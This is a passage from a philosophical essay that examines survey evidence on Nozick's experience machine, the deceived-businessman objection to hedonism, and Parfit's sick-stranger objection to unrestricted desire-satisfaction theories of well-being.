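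This conclusion is too quick, because a person who goes back for a simulated father may not be going back for pleasure. Half of De Brigard's respondents turned down Monaco, and a hedonist would have to say they were probably making a mistake. If these answers reflect what people value, they count against both hedonism and Nozick, but if they reflect only status quo bias, they are weak evidence about value.

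Weijers later tested the importance of relationships directly. He asked 140 people in the United States, recruited online, to imagine being offered a permanent place in an experience machine in 2062. Life inside would be vastly more enjoyable, free of illness and disability, and full of "enhanced versions" of their favourite people. Asked what was best for themselves, 42% said they should accept. He gave another 101 people the same scenario but added that all their family and friends had gone into machines of their own and would be out of reach whether or not they accepted. In this group, 68% said they should accept.

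He concludes that reality loses about half its value once existing relationships are gone. But both versions of the machine offered the experience of friendship. The added sentences changed only whether real friends were still outside, and the proportion staying out fell by 26 points. That suggests many people care about being with actual people, and not only about how it feels to be with them, which is hard for a hedonist to accept. But the same sentences also made life outside lonelier and so less pleasant, which a hedonist would accept as a reason to plug in, and the survey can't separate these two explanations.

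It also can't explain why 42% accepted in this survey when only 16% had accepted Nozick's original offer in 2012. The respondents were older or at least more varied, the wording was different, and virtual reality had become more familiar. Respondents who were interested in virtual reality, or who had felt depressed in the past week, were more likely to accept. But Weijers warns that he was "fishing" among many variables and had not corrected for how many he tested.

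### Reasons that break the rules

Several surveys also asked people to explain their answers, and many of the explanations ignored the terms of the thought experiment. Some respondents worried, for example, that the machine would break down, or that life inside would hold no surprises, although users would feel surprised. Psychologists and philosophers call this refusal to accept what a story stipulates imaginative resistance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Weijers found it in 34% of those who chose reality in Nozick's case. He attributed another 10% to overactive imagination, which means adding details that aren't in the story.

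The second category is open to dispute because Weijers included people who called the machine "scary or unnatural". The encyclopedia's objection is that artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. Someone who dislikes a wholly human-made world has understood the case.

Some of Weijers's respondents also cited responsibilities to others, although Nozick stipulates that nobody outside needs you. In Guido Löhr's 2018 survey, one philosopher said that he or she could not ignore a husband and son, and another said that a girlfriend would be sad. The encyclopedia classifies these answers as imaginative resistance and gives no separate figure for them. Counting both kinds of failure, Löhr found problems in the explanations of 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople.

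These shares are large, but they don't account for the majority against Nozick's machine. If we discard every faulty explanation that Weijers counted, up to 44% of the 66 students who chose reality, about 37 of them remain. They still outnumber the 13 who chose the machine by almost three to one, even if we keep all 13 without checking their reasons. But an explanation that sounds respectable can still be false. Weijers notes that people may invent a reason afterwards for a choice they made on a gut feeling, and status quo bias would not show up in what they wrote.

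### A pill instead of a tank

In another 2018 study, the philosophers Hindriks and Douven gave participants a short version of Nozick's case, and 29% accepted the machine. When they offered an experience pill instead, 53% accepted.

One explanation is that people are used to pills and find tanks and electrodes repellent. If so, people resist Nozick's machine partly because of its equipment. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the pill poses a different question. The pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world. Someone who takes it still meets real friends and does real work, but may no longer have feelings that suit the situation, such as grief at a funeral.

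This seems right, so Nozick would have expected much the same result. If people refuse the machine because they want contact with reality, more of them should accept a pleasure that preserves that contact. The pill is both more familiar and less disruptive than the machine, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each difference contributed to the increase. A pill that put its user to sleep and produced the machine's full illusion would better test whether the equipment matters.

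### Whose answers count?

Critics have asked why the opinions of first-year students should matter to a theory of well-being, and Smith complained that the samples were unrepresentative. Weijers points out that Smith's own respondents, who came from two countries and a range of backgrounds, answered much as De Brigard's students had. The sampling objection is also weaker than it looks, because philosophers had appealed to what nearly everyone would choose, and finding sizeable groups of ordinary people who choose otherwise is enough to cast doubt on that appeal.

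When Löhr tested philosophers, they also gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the machine. They were only slightly more consistent than laypeople, and they failed to respect the stipulations about as often. This weakens the defence that Nozick should have appealed to experts, whose judgements may deserve more weight because philosophers spend years learning to set aside irrelevant details. Philosophers may also be biased, since they have learned from generations of textbooks that the right answer is to refuse.

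The appeal to expertise survives in a weaker form. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen defends the standard methods of moral philosophy against surveys of this kind. He argues that expertise with thought experiments depends on how one considers the scenarios, so a philosopher's quick answer to a questionnaire may be a poor test of that expertise. On this view, philosophers are good at comparing cases, looking for hidden differences and revising their first reactions. But philosophers who dismissed hedonism in a paragraph hadn't made one such comparison, between the original machine and the reversed one.

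Smith's deeper objection, in *Affect, Rationality, and the Experience Machine*, is that people answering a survey about this choice are in the wrong emotional state, so the results are "almost worthless". There is some evidence that imagined and real choices differ. In *What we say and what we do*, participants could keep money by letting another person receive electric shocks, and they kept more when the money and the shocks were real.

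But that experiment concerns what people do, and someone who takes the money under temptation hasn't shown that shocking strangers is acceptable. A calm judgement about which life is better may be more reliable than a frightened decision beside a tank. Smith's objection also applies to Nozick's original argument, since his readers only imagine the machine. If imagining it is not enough, both that argument and the surveys fail.

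Most of the evidence comes from students and internet users in English-speaking countries. One exception is a study Inglis carried out at a Chinese university in 2021. She described a machine that produces a constant, heroin-like high with no virtual world, and asked whether a future with every sentient being plugged into it would be good and worth aiming for. Only 5.3% said yes. This result doesn't show whether Chinese students value reality more than others do, because both the machine and the question differed from those in the other studies. People may find pure bliss boring or disgusting to contemplate, and they may treat a question about the future of every sentient being as a moral one.

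### From refusal to the value of reality

The surveys most weaken the argument that the value of reality best explains why people refuse the machine. Weijers and Nicholls reject two of its premises: that the vast majority prefer reality once the scenario is free of distractions, and that the best explanation of the preference is that reality matters to people in itself. They reject the second because changing the status quo changes the answers so much.

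The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. Once Weijers had removed the irrelevant factors from Nozick's story, about a third of his students chose the machine for themselves, and 55% chose it for Boris. In his online survey, 42% chose it for themselves. Most people still chose reality for themselves, but the majorities were much smaller than in Nozick's original. The data don't establish the second claim. Status quo bias, squeamishness, duties and attachment to particular people all seem to influence the answers, but people could also have a real concern for reality. In the online survey, 58% turned down a vastly more enjoyable life when asked only what was best for themselves. Some of them were surely biased, but nobody has shown that all of them were.

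A majority choosing the machine would not prove hedonism either, since people who hold Rowland's Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism would also choose it. Weijers accepts that hedonism is "not magically saved". He points to another kind of case, where a man is happy because he wrongly believes that others love and respect him. This case doesn't involve moving from one life to another, so status quo bias is much less likely to distort judgements about it.

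## Two lives that feel the same: the deceived businessman

A businessman dies content, believing that his wife loved him, his children were fond of him, and his colleagues and neighbours respected him. In fact his wife was having affairs, his children hated him, and the people around him kept up appearances for their own gain. In *Me and My Life* (1994), the American philosopher Shelly Kagan compares this man with another businessman who has exactly the same experiences, but whose family really loves him and whose colleagues really respect him. The two lives contain the same pleasures and pains, so hedonism implies that they are equally good for the men who live them. Most philosophers who discuss the two cases think that the second man has the better life.

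Thomas Nagel had raised the issue in his essay *Death* (1970), with the example of a man whose friends betray him behind his back and who never suffers for it. Nagel thought it more natural to say that discovering a betrayal hurts because the betrayal is already bad for us than to say that betrayal is bad only because discovering it hurts.

His point bears on Kawall's (1999) defence of mental state theories in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-being*. Kawall suggests that when we judge deceived people to be worse off, we are picturing how devastated they would be if they learned the truth. Once we remember that they never learn it, he says, it becomes much harder to see how they are worse off. But if the businessman did learn the truth, he would presumably be devastated because nobody had loved him in all those years. If being unloved had not made him worse off, it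 is hard to see why he should grieve for himself. And when Weijers and Nicholls retell the story, both businessmen are already dead, so the deceived one can no longer discover the truth.

### Taking away the choice

The same kind of comparison works with Nozick's machine. In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2006) describes a pleasant, rich and freely chosen life in which someone writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries and is brave, witty and loving. He compares it with a life that feels exactly the same but takes place inside an experience machine. Crisp urges philosophers to take hedonism more seriously, and he presents the comparison as something hedonists have to answer.

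Hawkins retells Crisp's pair of lives as a story about identical twins. Molly has a splendid life in the real world and dies at 100. Scientists take her sister Polly just after birth and connect her to a machine that gives her the same experiences as Molly at every moment. Polly also dies at 100, content and unaware of the machine. Hawkins asks whether one twin had a better life than the other.

Most of the distortions that affect Nozick's version don't arise here. Status quo bias doesn't apply, because neither twin gives up one life for another and the reader isn't asked to. Nor does the fear that the machine will break down, because Polly's life is over and her machine worked throughout. Readers might refuse a place in the machine because they want to know how their children get on, but this story doesn't offer them one. The twins' lives are also equally enviable from the inside, so readers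 can compare them without having to say that life in a machine is bad.

Disgust at the machine itself could still influence our judgment. The businessman's case removes that influence too, because he lives in an ordinary house among real people.

Lin argues that this is the best way to use the machine against hedonism. He stipulates that nobody cares about or depends on the person inside it, and then reasons as follows:

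1. The person in reality has more well-being than the person in the machine.
2. If hedonism is true, the person in reality does not have more well-being.
3. So hedonism is false.

The argument makes no claim about what people would choose or what they care about, so it doesn't rely on an inference from our caring about something to its being good for us. A hedonist might complain that the first premise assumes that hedonism is false. Lin replies that the premises of any valid argument can't all be true unless its conclusion is. The argument would be circular only if nobody had a reason to accept the first premise apart from having already rejected hedonism. People who have never heard of hedonism can compare the two businessmen and conclude that one of them fared worse, though the argument is only as strong as that judgement.

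### When the machine offers no extra pleasure

Rowland put an equal-pleasure case to 81 people recruited online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. It adapts Weijers's story of Boris, a stranger who has spent half his life in a machine. In Rowland's version, half of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine and half in reality, and his future will be just as long and happy whether he chooses the machine or real life. The machine won't malfunction, Boris won't remember choosing, and he will die if he refuses to choose. Rowland asked what was best for Boris himself, and 73 people answered that he should choose real life. Seven of the eight who chose the machine gave explanations showing they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

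In Weijers's survey, the machine had supplied nearly all of Boris's best experiences, and 55% of respondents chose it for him. The samples differed, but the contrast suggests that people chose the machine almost entirely for the extra pleasure.

Rowland's respondents could not answer that the two lives would be equally good, which is what a hedonist believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a mistake serious enough to undermine the study. Rowland's defence is that the respondents also had to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference which life Boris chose, and most expressed the view that reality matters in itself. Rowland also expects indifferent people to tick the two boxes about equally often. If so, eight votes for the machine suggest at most about sixteen indifferent people, or about a fifth of the sample.

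This last part of the defence is weak, because people who are nearly sure the lives are equal may have a reason to choose the real one every time.

### Reality as a free extra

Suppose a hedonist is 95% sure that only pleasure is good for people in itself, but thinks there is a 5% chance that contact with reality is too. If so, that contact adds some amount *v* to a life. The real life and the machine life contain the same pleasures, so the real life's expected value is higher by 0.05 × *v*. Even a committed hedonist should therefore choose the real life.

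Weijers and Nicholls call this the "freebie" problem, and they think it affects both Lin's comparison and the businessman example. They show that the same kind of comparison would work just as well against a rival theory. If two lives satisfy a person's desires equally well, but one is full of good feeling and the other has very little, even a staunch desire theorist should pick the first, to be on the safe side. That choice is therefore no evidence for or against the desire theory.

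This is a good objection to reading Rowland's 90% as a vote against hedonism. It is less effective against Lin's argument, which depends on a judgement about the two lives, not a choice between them. A hedonist can choose the real life as a precaution without believing that it is better, just as someone can pick up a free raffle ticket without believing that it will win. Weijers and Nicholls reply that choosing a life and intuitively valuing it more highly are much the same in most cases. That may be true of survey respondents, but it doesn't fit the usual reaction to the businessman. A small chance that reality matters would justify a slight preference for the undeceived life, whereas many readers feel that the deceived man has missed most of what he cared about.

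Weijers and Nicholls prefer a comparison that sets pleasure against contact with reality. They suggest describing a very pleasant life spent entirely in a machine and an only slightly pleasant life in reality, then asking people to rate from one to ten how good each life was for the person living it. Unless the vast majority rate the machine life higher, they say, it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false. This design discourages hedging, but people who hold Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism would also rate the machine life higher. Collecting the same ratings for two equally pleasant lives would help. Respondents could then give both lives a seven, and if they didn't, the gap would show how much they thought the deceived person had lost.

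### Is he worse off, or is something else wrong?

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), argue that moral judgements affect these comparisons. Crisp's real life is morally better because the person living it contributes to the world, while the person in the machine doesn't. Readers may mistake this for its being better for the person who lives it.

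The explanation fits Crisp's pair, with its great novel and scientific discoveries, better than it fits the businessmen. A man whose wife deceives him may be as generous to her, and as useful to his customers, as a man whose wife loves him. The moral difference between the two businessmen lies in how other people treat them. Polly is also a victim of a crime, because scientists abduct her at birth. We could be mistaking our anger at the people who wronged the businessman and Polly for a judgement that their lives went badly.

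A case without wrongdoers would help separate the two. A woman's husband, for example, might have an undiagnosed neurological condition that leaves him unable to feel affection. He believes he loves her and behaves exactly as a loving husband would. Nobody lies to her or gains at her expense, and she does as much good as she would have in any other marriage. It still seems that she has missed something, and that the loss is hers. The reaction is milder than in the businessman's case, which suggests that anger at his family accounts for part of our response to him, but not all of it.

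Kagan was cautious about what such cases show. He argued that whatever benefits a person must make some difference in that person, and he suggested distinguishing how well off someone is from how well their life is going. The deception might then make the businessman's life go worse without making him any worse off. This would save hedonism as a theory of how well off people are. But anyone who thinks that being loved is good for us will reject the premise that a benefit must make a difference in the person who receives it, because being loved consists partly in what goes on in somebody else.

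### Could a family keep it up for years?

Bramble doubts that readers can imagine this case. He thinks neither a family nor Nozick's machine could fake love for years, so the deceived man would miss some of the pleasures of love and would probably feel alienated from the people around him. If so, hedonists can agree that he is worse off. Bramble then imagines a severely autistic man who, he assumes, can't experience these pleasures at all, and suggests that such a man would lose nothing if his family didn't love him. The assumption is a poor description of autistic people in general, and even for a man who fits it, the claim that he would lose nothing is disputable.

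Bramble finds it hard to have clear intuitions about two lives that are identical from birth to death. He is tempted to say that, with only one stream of experience, there would be only one person. He also wonders whether some experiences, such as that of choosing freely, can be copied.

Critics of hedonism don't need the two lives to feel exactly the same. Hedonism implies that any two lives with the same balance of pleasure over pain are equally good, so the two men can have quite different experiences as long as neither enjoys himself more. The deception can also be smaller. Hawkins mentions L. W. Sumner's example of someone who is happy in a relationship and doesn't know that their partner is unfaithful. The partner could also be affectionate and be hiding only a single affair. In Weijers and Nicholls's version of the businessman, his business partner has been stealing from the firm,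 which is about to go bankrupt, and no one has to fake love to hide the theft from him.

### An intuition that is usually useful

Hedonists may also try to explain why people would value reality even if it did them no good in itself. In *Reasons and the Good*, Crisp introduces Nozick's machine and then turns to evolution. As *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution* (2007) reconstructs his argument, evolution explains why people tend to value accomplishment and authenticity, and this casts some doubt on whether these have any value apart from pleasure.

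Such an explanation might begin with the dangers of being content with appearances. Someone who is satisfied with merely seeming to have caught a fish goes hungry, and someone who doesn't care whether allies are loyal is in danger when they aren't. As in Silverstein's account, the preference for reality over appearance would then persist even in rare cases like the businessman's, where deception has no bad effects.

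Bramble's objection to Silverstein applies here too, because evolution can explain the belief that pleasure is good for us just as easily. Lin adds that even if we value what we do because it helps us reproduce, this doesn't make reproduction a better candidate for what is really good than anything else we value. A hedonist can answer that we know how good pleasure is from feeling it, so we don't need to trust an inherited belief. Perhaps we can learn from feeling pleasure that it is good, but we can't learn that nothing else is, which is the part of hedonism that the businessman's case challenges.

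### Accepting that he lost nothing

A hedonist can agree that the two businessmen are equally well off. To make the corresponding claim about the machine easier to accept, Crisp's *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality* imagines a shared virtual world, much like Bramble's communal machine. Its users make choices, form friendships and climb a virtual Kilimanjaro that takes as much planning and skill as the real one. Crisp says that once we see how many good things such a world can contain, it becomes questionable whether the difference between real and virtual matters to well-being at all. He concludes that the experience machine has been a distraction, and that the useful question is what other than pleasure might be good for us in either kind of world.

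Crisp may be right about mountains, but the businessman already lives in the real world, and he lacks the love and respect he thinks he has. A person in Crisp's shared world could have both, or could be deceived in the same way. So doubting that physical reality matters doesn't help hedonists with this case.

Hedonists can still explain much of what is wrong with the situation. The wife and children treat the man badly, such secrets usually come out, and anyone choosing a life for a friend should avoid one that could collapse at any moment. But hedonists can't say that his family's contempt was itself bad for him. Whether that is acceptable depends on how strong the rest of the case for hedonism is. We could accept a theory with one unwelcome implication if it had no serious rivals, but hedonism's main rivals are all consistent with the common judgement about the businessman.

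### Hedonism with a bonus for truth

Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism, which gives more weight to pleasures taken in truths, avoids the unwelcome verdict that the two lives are equally good. If each businessman takes ten units of pleasure in his family's love, and pleasures taken in falsehoods count for a tenth of their normal value, the loved man gains ten units of well-being and the deceived man gains one. The figure of a tenth is invented, but any discount would rank the loved man's life higher.

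So the case is not an objection to Feldman's theory, which is no longer a mental state theory. Lin notes that other philosophers, including Serena Olsaretti and Michael Zimmerman, doubt that such a theory is really hedonism. It isn't hedonism by Crisp's definition. Crisp takes hedonists to hold that a pleasure is good only because it is pleasant, while Feldman holds that its truth also contributes to its value.

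The theory still differs from the view that love is good for people whether or not they enjoy it. A third businessman might have a family who truly loves him but be too depressed to take pleasure in anything. Truth-adjusted hedonism increases the value of pleasures, and this man has none, so it implies that his family's love does him no good in itself. An objective list theorist can say it does him some good. Readers who think that friendship and knowledge are worthless to someone who doesn't enjoy them will prefer Feldman's answer.

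### Many goods, all of them experiences

Richard Kraut (2017) rejects hedonism but keeps to a mental state theory. *Oysters and Experience Machines* defends "experientialism", the view that well-being consists of many goods, all of them experiences, and that pleasure is only one part of a good experience. Kraut says we would be deeply disappointed if somebody gave us the pleasure of hearing an orchestra without the sound. Pleasure may be an ingredient of every good experience without being the only thing that makes it good, just as a dish that always needs spice isn't good only because of the spice.

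Kraut then argues that illusion often doesn't make an experience worse for the person having it. Someone in the machine who seems to hear a violinist play Bach in a perfect hall enjoys the music as much as a real audience would, and Kraut thinks the experience is just as good for them. A small child who enters the machine to taste chocolate cake forever makes a bad choice, but eating real cake forever would be equally bad for her, because either life is too narrow. And people who spend their days reading novels are absorbed in characters who don't exist and whom they can't affect. If contact with reality were as important as Nozick says, Kraut argues, we would have to think poorly of such a life.

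These examples show that some good things are still good when they are illusory, but they have little bearing on the businessman. Music lovers mostly want the sound of Bach, which the machine supplies. The businessman wants his wife's love, and her behaviour only seems to express it. Readers of *Madame Bovary* know that they are reading fiction, so nobody is deceiving them.

The case therefore challenges experientialism as directly as it challenges hedonism. The two businessmen have all the same experiences, including those Kraut values for reasons other than pleasure, so Kraut has to count their lives as equally good. He acknowledges this gap, listing false friends who betray us behind our backs as "unfinished business".

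He also suggests, as a fallback, that even if some goods are not experiences, enough good experience may be better than any amount of them, in which case it would make little practical difference if experientialism were false. Accepting this means conceding that the loved businessman is better off, because when two lives contain equal experiences, any other good makes one of them better. The fallback also doesn't settle smaller trade-offs. Someone might have to choose between a happy marriage to a partner who secretly despises them and a slightly less happy one to a partner who loves them. Both marriages contain plenty of good experience, and a person could reasonably choose the second for their own sake.

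### What the deceived man lacks

If the deceived businessman is worse off, there is still more than one explanation of why. Desire theorists can say that he wanted his family to love him and they didn't. Hawkins points out that someone could instead say that he didn't know the truth about his own life, and that knowing such things is good for a person. She separates these explanations with four lives that are alike except for one wish of Polly's, such as a wish to visit Japan:

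| What happens | If getting what she wants is good for her | If knowing the facts of her life is good for her |
|---|---|---|
| She gets her wish and knows it | Better | Better |
| She gets her wish and never knows it | Better | Worse |
| She doesn't get her wish and knows it | Worse | Better |
| She doesn't get her wish and never knows it | Worse | Worse |

A theory can also count both goods. The businessman belongs in the bottom row, where both explanations lead to the same verdict, so we can't use his case to tell which is right. To decide between them, we need a case in which someone gets what they want and never finds out.

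## Parfit's stranger and the argument against unrestricted desire theories

Parfit describes such a case in the first person. He meets a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease, feels sympathy, and strongly wants the stranger to be cured. They never meet again. Later the stranger recovers, and Parfit never hears of it.

The recovery is plainly good for the stranger. Parfit asks whether it is also good for the narrator, the well-wisher who wanted it. The unrestricted desire theory counts every desire, whatever it is about, so it implies that the cure makes the well-wisher's own life go better. Parfit finds this implausible and says we should reject the theory. His argument takes only a few lines, but Heathwood wrote in 2020 that the problem still had no received solution. Heathwood calls it the problem of remote desires, which are desires about things that don't seem to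 involve the desirer's own life.

### Where the train comes from

Philosophers often call this case "the stranger on the train", although the appendix mentions no train. The train comes from an earlier chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, in which Parfit talks to a fellow passenger who isn't ill. She tells him about her ambitions and her chances of achieving them, and by the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows they won't meet again and his desire won't last.

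Parfit uses that passage to show that some desires don't depend on their own persistence, not to make a point about well-being. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if he still feels like swimming then, but the man who wishes the passenger well wants her to succeed whether or not he goes on caring about it. In another appendix, Parfit applies the example to well-being and denies that her success would be good for him if he never knew of it. James Griffin, whose book *Well-Being* Parfit had seen in manuscript, also wrote about a stranger on a train who has ambitions. Later authors have merged the stories. In Barrett's (2025) *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, for example, the sick stranger is on the train.

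The wording of the sick stranger's case also changed. In the 1984 printing, the cure comes "much later, when I have forgotten our meeting", so one could reply that the cure does the well-wisher no good only because he no longer wants it. The version philosophers usually quote doesn't say he has forgotten, so he may still want the cure when it happens.

### The theory in numbers

Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, defends the theory that Parfit rejects. Lukas states it as three theses:

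1. Every satisfied desire is intrinsically good for the person who has it, and every frustrated desire is intrinsically bad for that person.
2. The value of a satisfied desire equals its intensity, and the value of a frustrated desire equals minus its intensity.
3. The value of a life, for the person who lives it, is the sum of the values of all the satisfied and frustrated desires it contains.

Suppose the well-wisher has only three desires in his life, with invented intensities. He wants to keep his job (intensity 9), and he keeps it. He wants to publish a novel (intensity 6), and never does. He also wants the stranger to recover (intensity 4).

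| | Job | Novel | Stranger | Value of his life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger recovers | +9 | −6 | +4 | 7 |
| The stranger dies | +9 | −6 | −4 | −1 |
| He never meets the stranger | +9 | −6 | none | 3 |

He feels, does and believes the same things in the first two rows, yet his life is 8 units better in the first. The difference is twice the intensity of his desire because the stranger's recovery satisfies a desire that would otherwise be frustrated. The third row shows that, on this theory, becoming fond of a stranger can make one's own life better or worse, depending on whether the stranger recovers.

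On Lukas's theory, the well-wisher benefits from the combination of his wanting the cure and its happening, not from the cure itself. Lukas works out how well someone is doing at a given moment by adding up the desires the person has at that moment. If the well-wisher has stopped thinking about the stranger by the day of the cure, he is no better off on that day. The cure adds to the value of his life as a whole, through the period in which he wanted it. So a reader who thinks he is no better off that day hasn't yet disagreed with the theory.

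### The objection and its relatives

Lukas puts Parfit's objection in the form of an argument with two premises:

1. If the unrestricted theory is true, it would be intrinsically good for the well-wisher if his desire about the stranger were satisfied, and intrinsically bad for him if it were frustrated.
2. It would be neither good nor bad for him.
3. So the unrestricted theory is false.

The first premise applies the theory, so the dispute is about the second. To make the second as plausible as possible, Lukas supposes that the well-wisher soon forgets the stranger, has no wish to help with the cure or hear about it, and dies long before it happens, so the cure has no effect on him. Lukas also makes the desire fairly mild, whereas Parfit's well-wisher strongly wants the cure. This change matters when Lukas later defends the theory.

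Other philosophers have produced similar cases. Someone might want the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, or a distant star to have a certain chemical composition, or people in the 29th century to flourish. Lukas also mentions a wish that Napoleon's favourite colour was blue. On the unrestricted theory, each of these desires makes the person's life better if it happens to be satisfied and worse if it isn't. Griffin thought the problem was that people's desires "spread themselves so widely over the world" that many of their objects have no plausible connection with those people's well-being.

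A reader may dismiss the wish about atoms because it is a silly thing to care about, but that is a separate objection to desire theories, like the one about Rawls's man who counts blades of grass. Barrett therefore sets worthless desires aside and concentrates on sensible ones, such as wanting a sick person to recover or future people to flourish. If satisfying these desires still seems to do nothing for the person who has them, silliness can't be the reason. The atoms case still has an advantage, because a prime number of atoms benefits nobody else. In the stranger's case, the patient's enormous benefit may distract us from a small one to the well-wisher.

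Barrett also thinks the well-wisher's ignorance is a distraction. Even if the well-wisher has wanted the stranger to recover ever since they met, and hears of the recovery when it happens, Barrett finds it implausible that he is better off simply because he got what he wanted. This case is harder to judge because the news would presumably please him, and almost everyone agrees that pleasure is good for the person who feels it. We would have to imagine the satisfied desire without the pleasure. Parfit's version is useful because the well-wisher never hears of the recovery, and so gets no pleasure from the news.

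### Does a benefit have to change the person?

Many readers find the second premise obvious, but some have also argued for it. The simplest argument is that the cure has nothing to do with the well-wisher, since it happens to someone else and would have happened even if he had never existed. Lukas replies that this is true of the cure but not of what his theory counts as good, which is the combination of the cure and the well-wisher's desire for it. A critic can answer that the well-wisher has this desire whether the stranger lives or dies, so the only part of the combination that varies is the cure, which has nothing to do with him. But this doesn't settle the matter, because a whole can have a value that its parts lack, as Parfit pointed out about knowledge and enjoyment.

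Another argument appeals to experience. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* agrees with Kagan that nobody benefits from the number of atoms being prime, because it makes no difference to the person's lived experience. Hedonists can say the same about the stranger's cure, so Parfit's case is no problem for them. But the contempt of the deceived businessman's family makes no difference to his experience either. A desire theorist who accepts this argument gives up the explanation of why the businessman is worse off than the man whose family loves him.

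Kagan (1992), in *The Limits of Well-Being*, develops a more ambitious argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. A change in someone's well-being must involve a change in that person.
2. A person simply is a body and a mind.
3. So a change in someone's well-being must involve a change in that person's body or mind.

The journal misprinted the second premise as the claim that a person is a collection of mental states, and corrected it in an *Erratum*. The misprinted premise would have led directly to a mental state theory, whereas the correct one allows for bodily changes that a person never feels.

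Lukas illustrates the argument with two possible worlds that differ by a single atom, far away from him. The total number of atoms is prime in one world but not in the other. If he wants it to be prime, the unrestricted theory implies that his life is better in the first world, although he is physically and mentally the same in both. According to Lukas, Kagan admits that he can't prove that a benefit must change the person who receives it, but finds the idea "overwhelmingly plausible".

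Lukas accepts that a difference in value requires a difference in the thing that has the value, but he says that we evaluate a life, which is not the same thing as the person who lives it. He asks the reader to imagine having an exact duplicate who lives alone in an otherwise empty world. The duplicate has the same body and brain, but he has no children, teaches no classes and lives in no country. Although the two people are alike, their lives are very different. Lukas infers that a person's life includes his relations to other things, including whether his beliefs are true and whether he gets what he wants. The stranger's fate therefore changes the well-wisher's life, even though it doesn't change the well-wisher.

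Kagan had allowed for this reply in a footnote, where he raised the possibility that a person's being well off and that person's life going well are different things, an idea he later applied to the deceived businessman. But Lukas needs the more specific claim that getting what one wants always makes one's life better. A thorough biographer might record the stranger's recovery, but might also record that the well-wisher lived in St Louis, and nobody thinks that living in St Louis is good for people in itself. So Lukas has shown that the cure could benefit the well-wisher without changing him, but not that it does.

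That is enough to answer Kagan's argument. Desire theorists would find it awkward to rely on the argument anyway, because it also implies that the love of one's family is not a benefit in itself.

### Accepting that the cure is good for the well-wisher

Lukas concludes that Parfit's second premise is false. The cure does benefit the well-wisher, but so slightly that we mistake the benefit for none. Over a lifetime, he suggests, each person has perhaps millions or even billions of desires, and the strongest are nearly all about themselves and what is close to them. Roger Federer, for example, has many desires about tennis and, like everyone else, wants to keep breathing. Desires about family, friends and work are a little less central, and desires about strangers are among the least central. When we ask whether the cure would make our own lives better, we notice that it would get us none of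 the things we care about most, and we conclude that it would make no difference.

The arithmetic supports part of this. If the rest of the well-wisher's life is worth 10,000 units, his desire of intensity 4 brings the total to 10,004 if it is satisfied and 9,996 if it is frustrated, a difference of less than 0.1%. Nobody could be expected to notice so small a difference by reflecting on how good the two lives are.

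But people do recognise tiny benefits when they think about them. Scratching an itch makes almost no difference to a lifetime, but people readily agree that the relief is good for the person who feels it. If the stranger's cure were a benefit of the same size, people should also say "yes, but only a little" when asked about it. Most don't, so the small size of the benefit can't be the whole explanation.

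In *Hidden Desires*, Yu (2022) raises a related problem. Suppose the well-wisher enjoys meeting strangers and forms a strong desire about each one's life. He never sees any of them again, but all these desires are satisfied. If he meets a thousand strangers and each desire has an intensity of 6, the desires add 6,000 units to his life, yet he doesn't seem to benefit much from them. Lukas can't explain this by saying that remote desires are few and weak, because these are many and strong. Even Parfit's original well-wisher had a strong desire.

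Yu's solution is that the story leaves out a second desire. People who want something usually also want to know whether they have got it, and in Parfit's case this second desire is frustrated. If the well-wisher's desire for the stranger to recover has an intensity of 6, and his desire to know about it has an intensity of 4, he gains only 2 units overall. Yu thinks we mistake this reduced benefit for no benefit. The explanation also covers the other cases, since nobody can count the atoms in the universe or find out Napoleon's favourite colour.

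But if the stranger dies, the well-wisher remains just as ignorant, and his life contains two frustrated desires, worth −6 and −4, for a total of −10. The stranger's recovery still makes a difference of 12 units, as it would if the well-wisher had no wish to know. Yu's hidden desire can explain why having an unanswered wish about a stranger doesn't seem to enrich a life, but not why the stranger's living or dying seems to make no difference to how good that life is.

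Yu also supports the theory by comparing two versions of the case. In both, the well-wisher meets the stranger, who later recovers without his knowledge, but he wants the recovery only in the first. Yu finds it plausible that his life goes slightly better in that version. Readers who agree may be responding to his kindness, though, since a man who wants a sick person to recover is more sympathetic than one who doesn't care. A fairer test would compare two equally kind well-wishers who never hear any news, one whose stranger recovers and one whose stranger dies. It is hard to see that the first man had the better life.

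Lukas also argues that the well-wisher must care whether the stranger recovers, since he desires it, and that the recovery must therefore have some relevance to his well-being. This infers what is good for people from what matters to them, a step that Silverstein criticised in the argument from Nozick's machine. The well-wisher may care about the recovery entirely for the stranger's sake.

Parfit suggests why philosophers have been tempted to take this step. The painter J. M. W. Turner wanted his pictures to hang together in a gallery of their own. It seems reasonable for him to have pursued this even if it made him somewhat less happy. Anyone who thinks it is irrational to act against one's own interests must then say that the gallery was in Turner's interests, and that people who refuse to build it a century after his death are harming him. Parfit avoids this conclusion by denying that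 rational people always do what is best for themselves. We can then say that it makes sense to care about a gallery or a stranger without claiming that the outcome makes one's own life better.

### What this answer costs

A desire theorist who follows Lukas has to accept large benefits as well as the negligible one to a man on a train, because some people care intensely about remote things. If someone's strongest wish is for people to flourish centuries from now, the theory implies that this person's life is far better if those people do flourish. Yu concedes this, since a desire about future people can be much stronger than the desire to know what becomes of them. Yu expects few people to believe that the benefit could be so large, and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

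The theory also has trouble accounting for self-sacrifice. Barrett, following the philosopher Mark Overvold, considers someone who chooses to suffer a serious injury or give away a huge sum because, on balance, he wants to help others. If every satisfied desire counts towards his own good, he seems to have done what was best for himself. A defender can reply that the injury will frustrate some of the man's later desires, but if his desire to help was strong enough to outweigh them, the theory still implies that he is better off overall.

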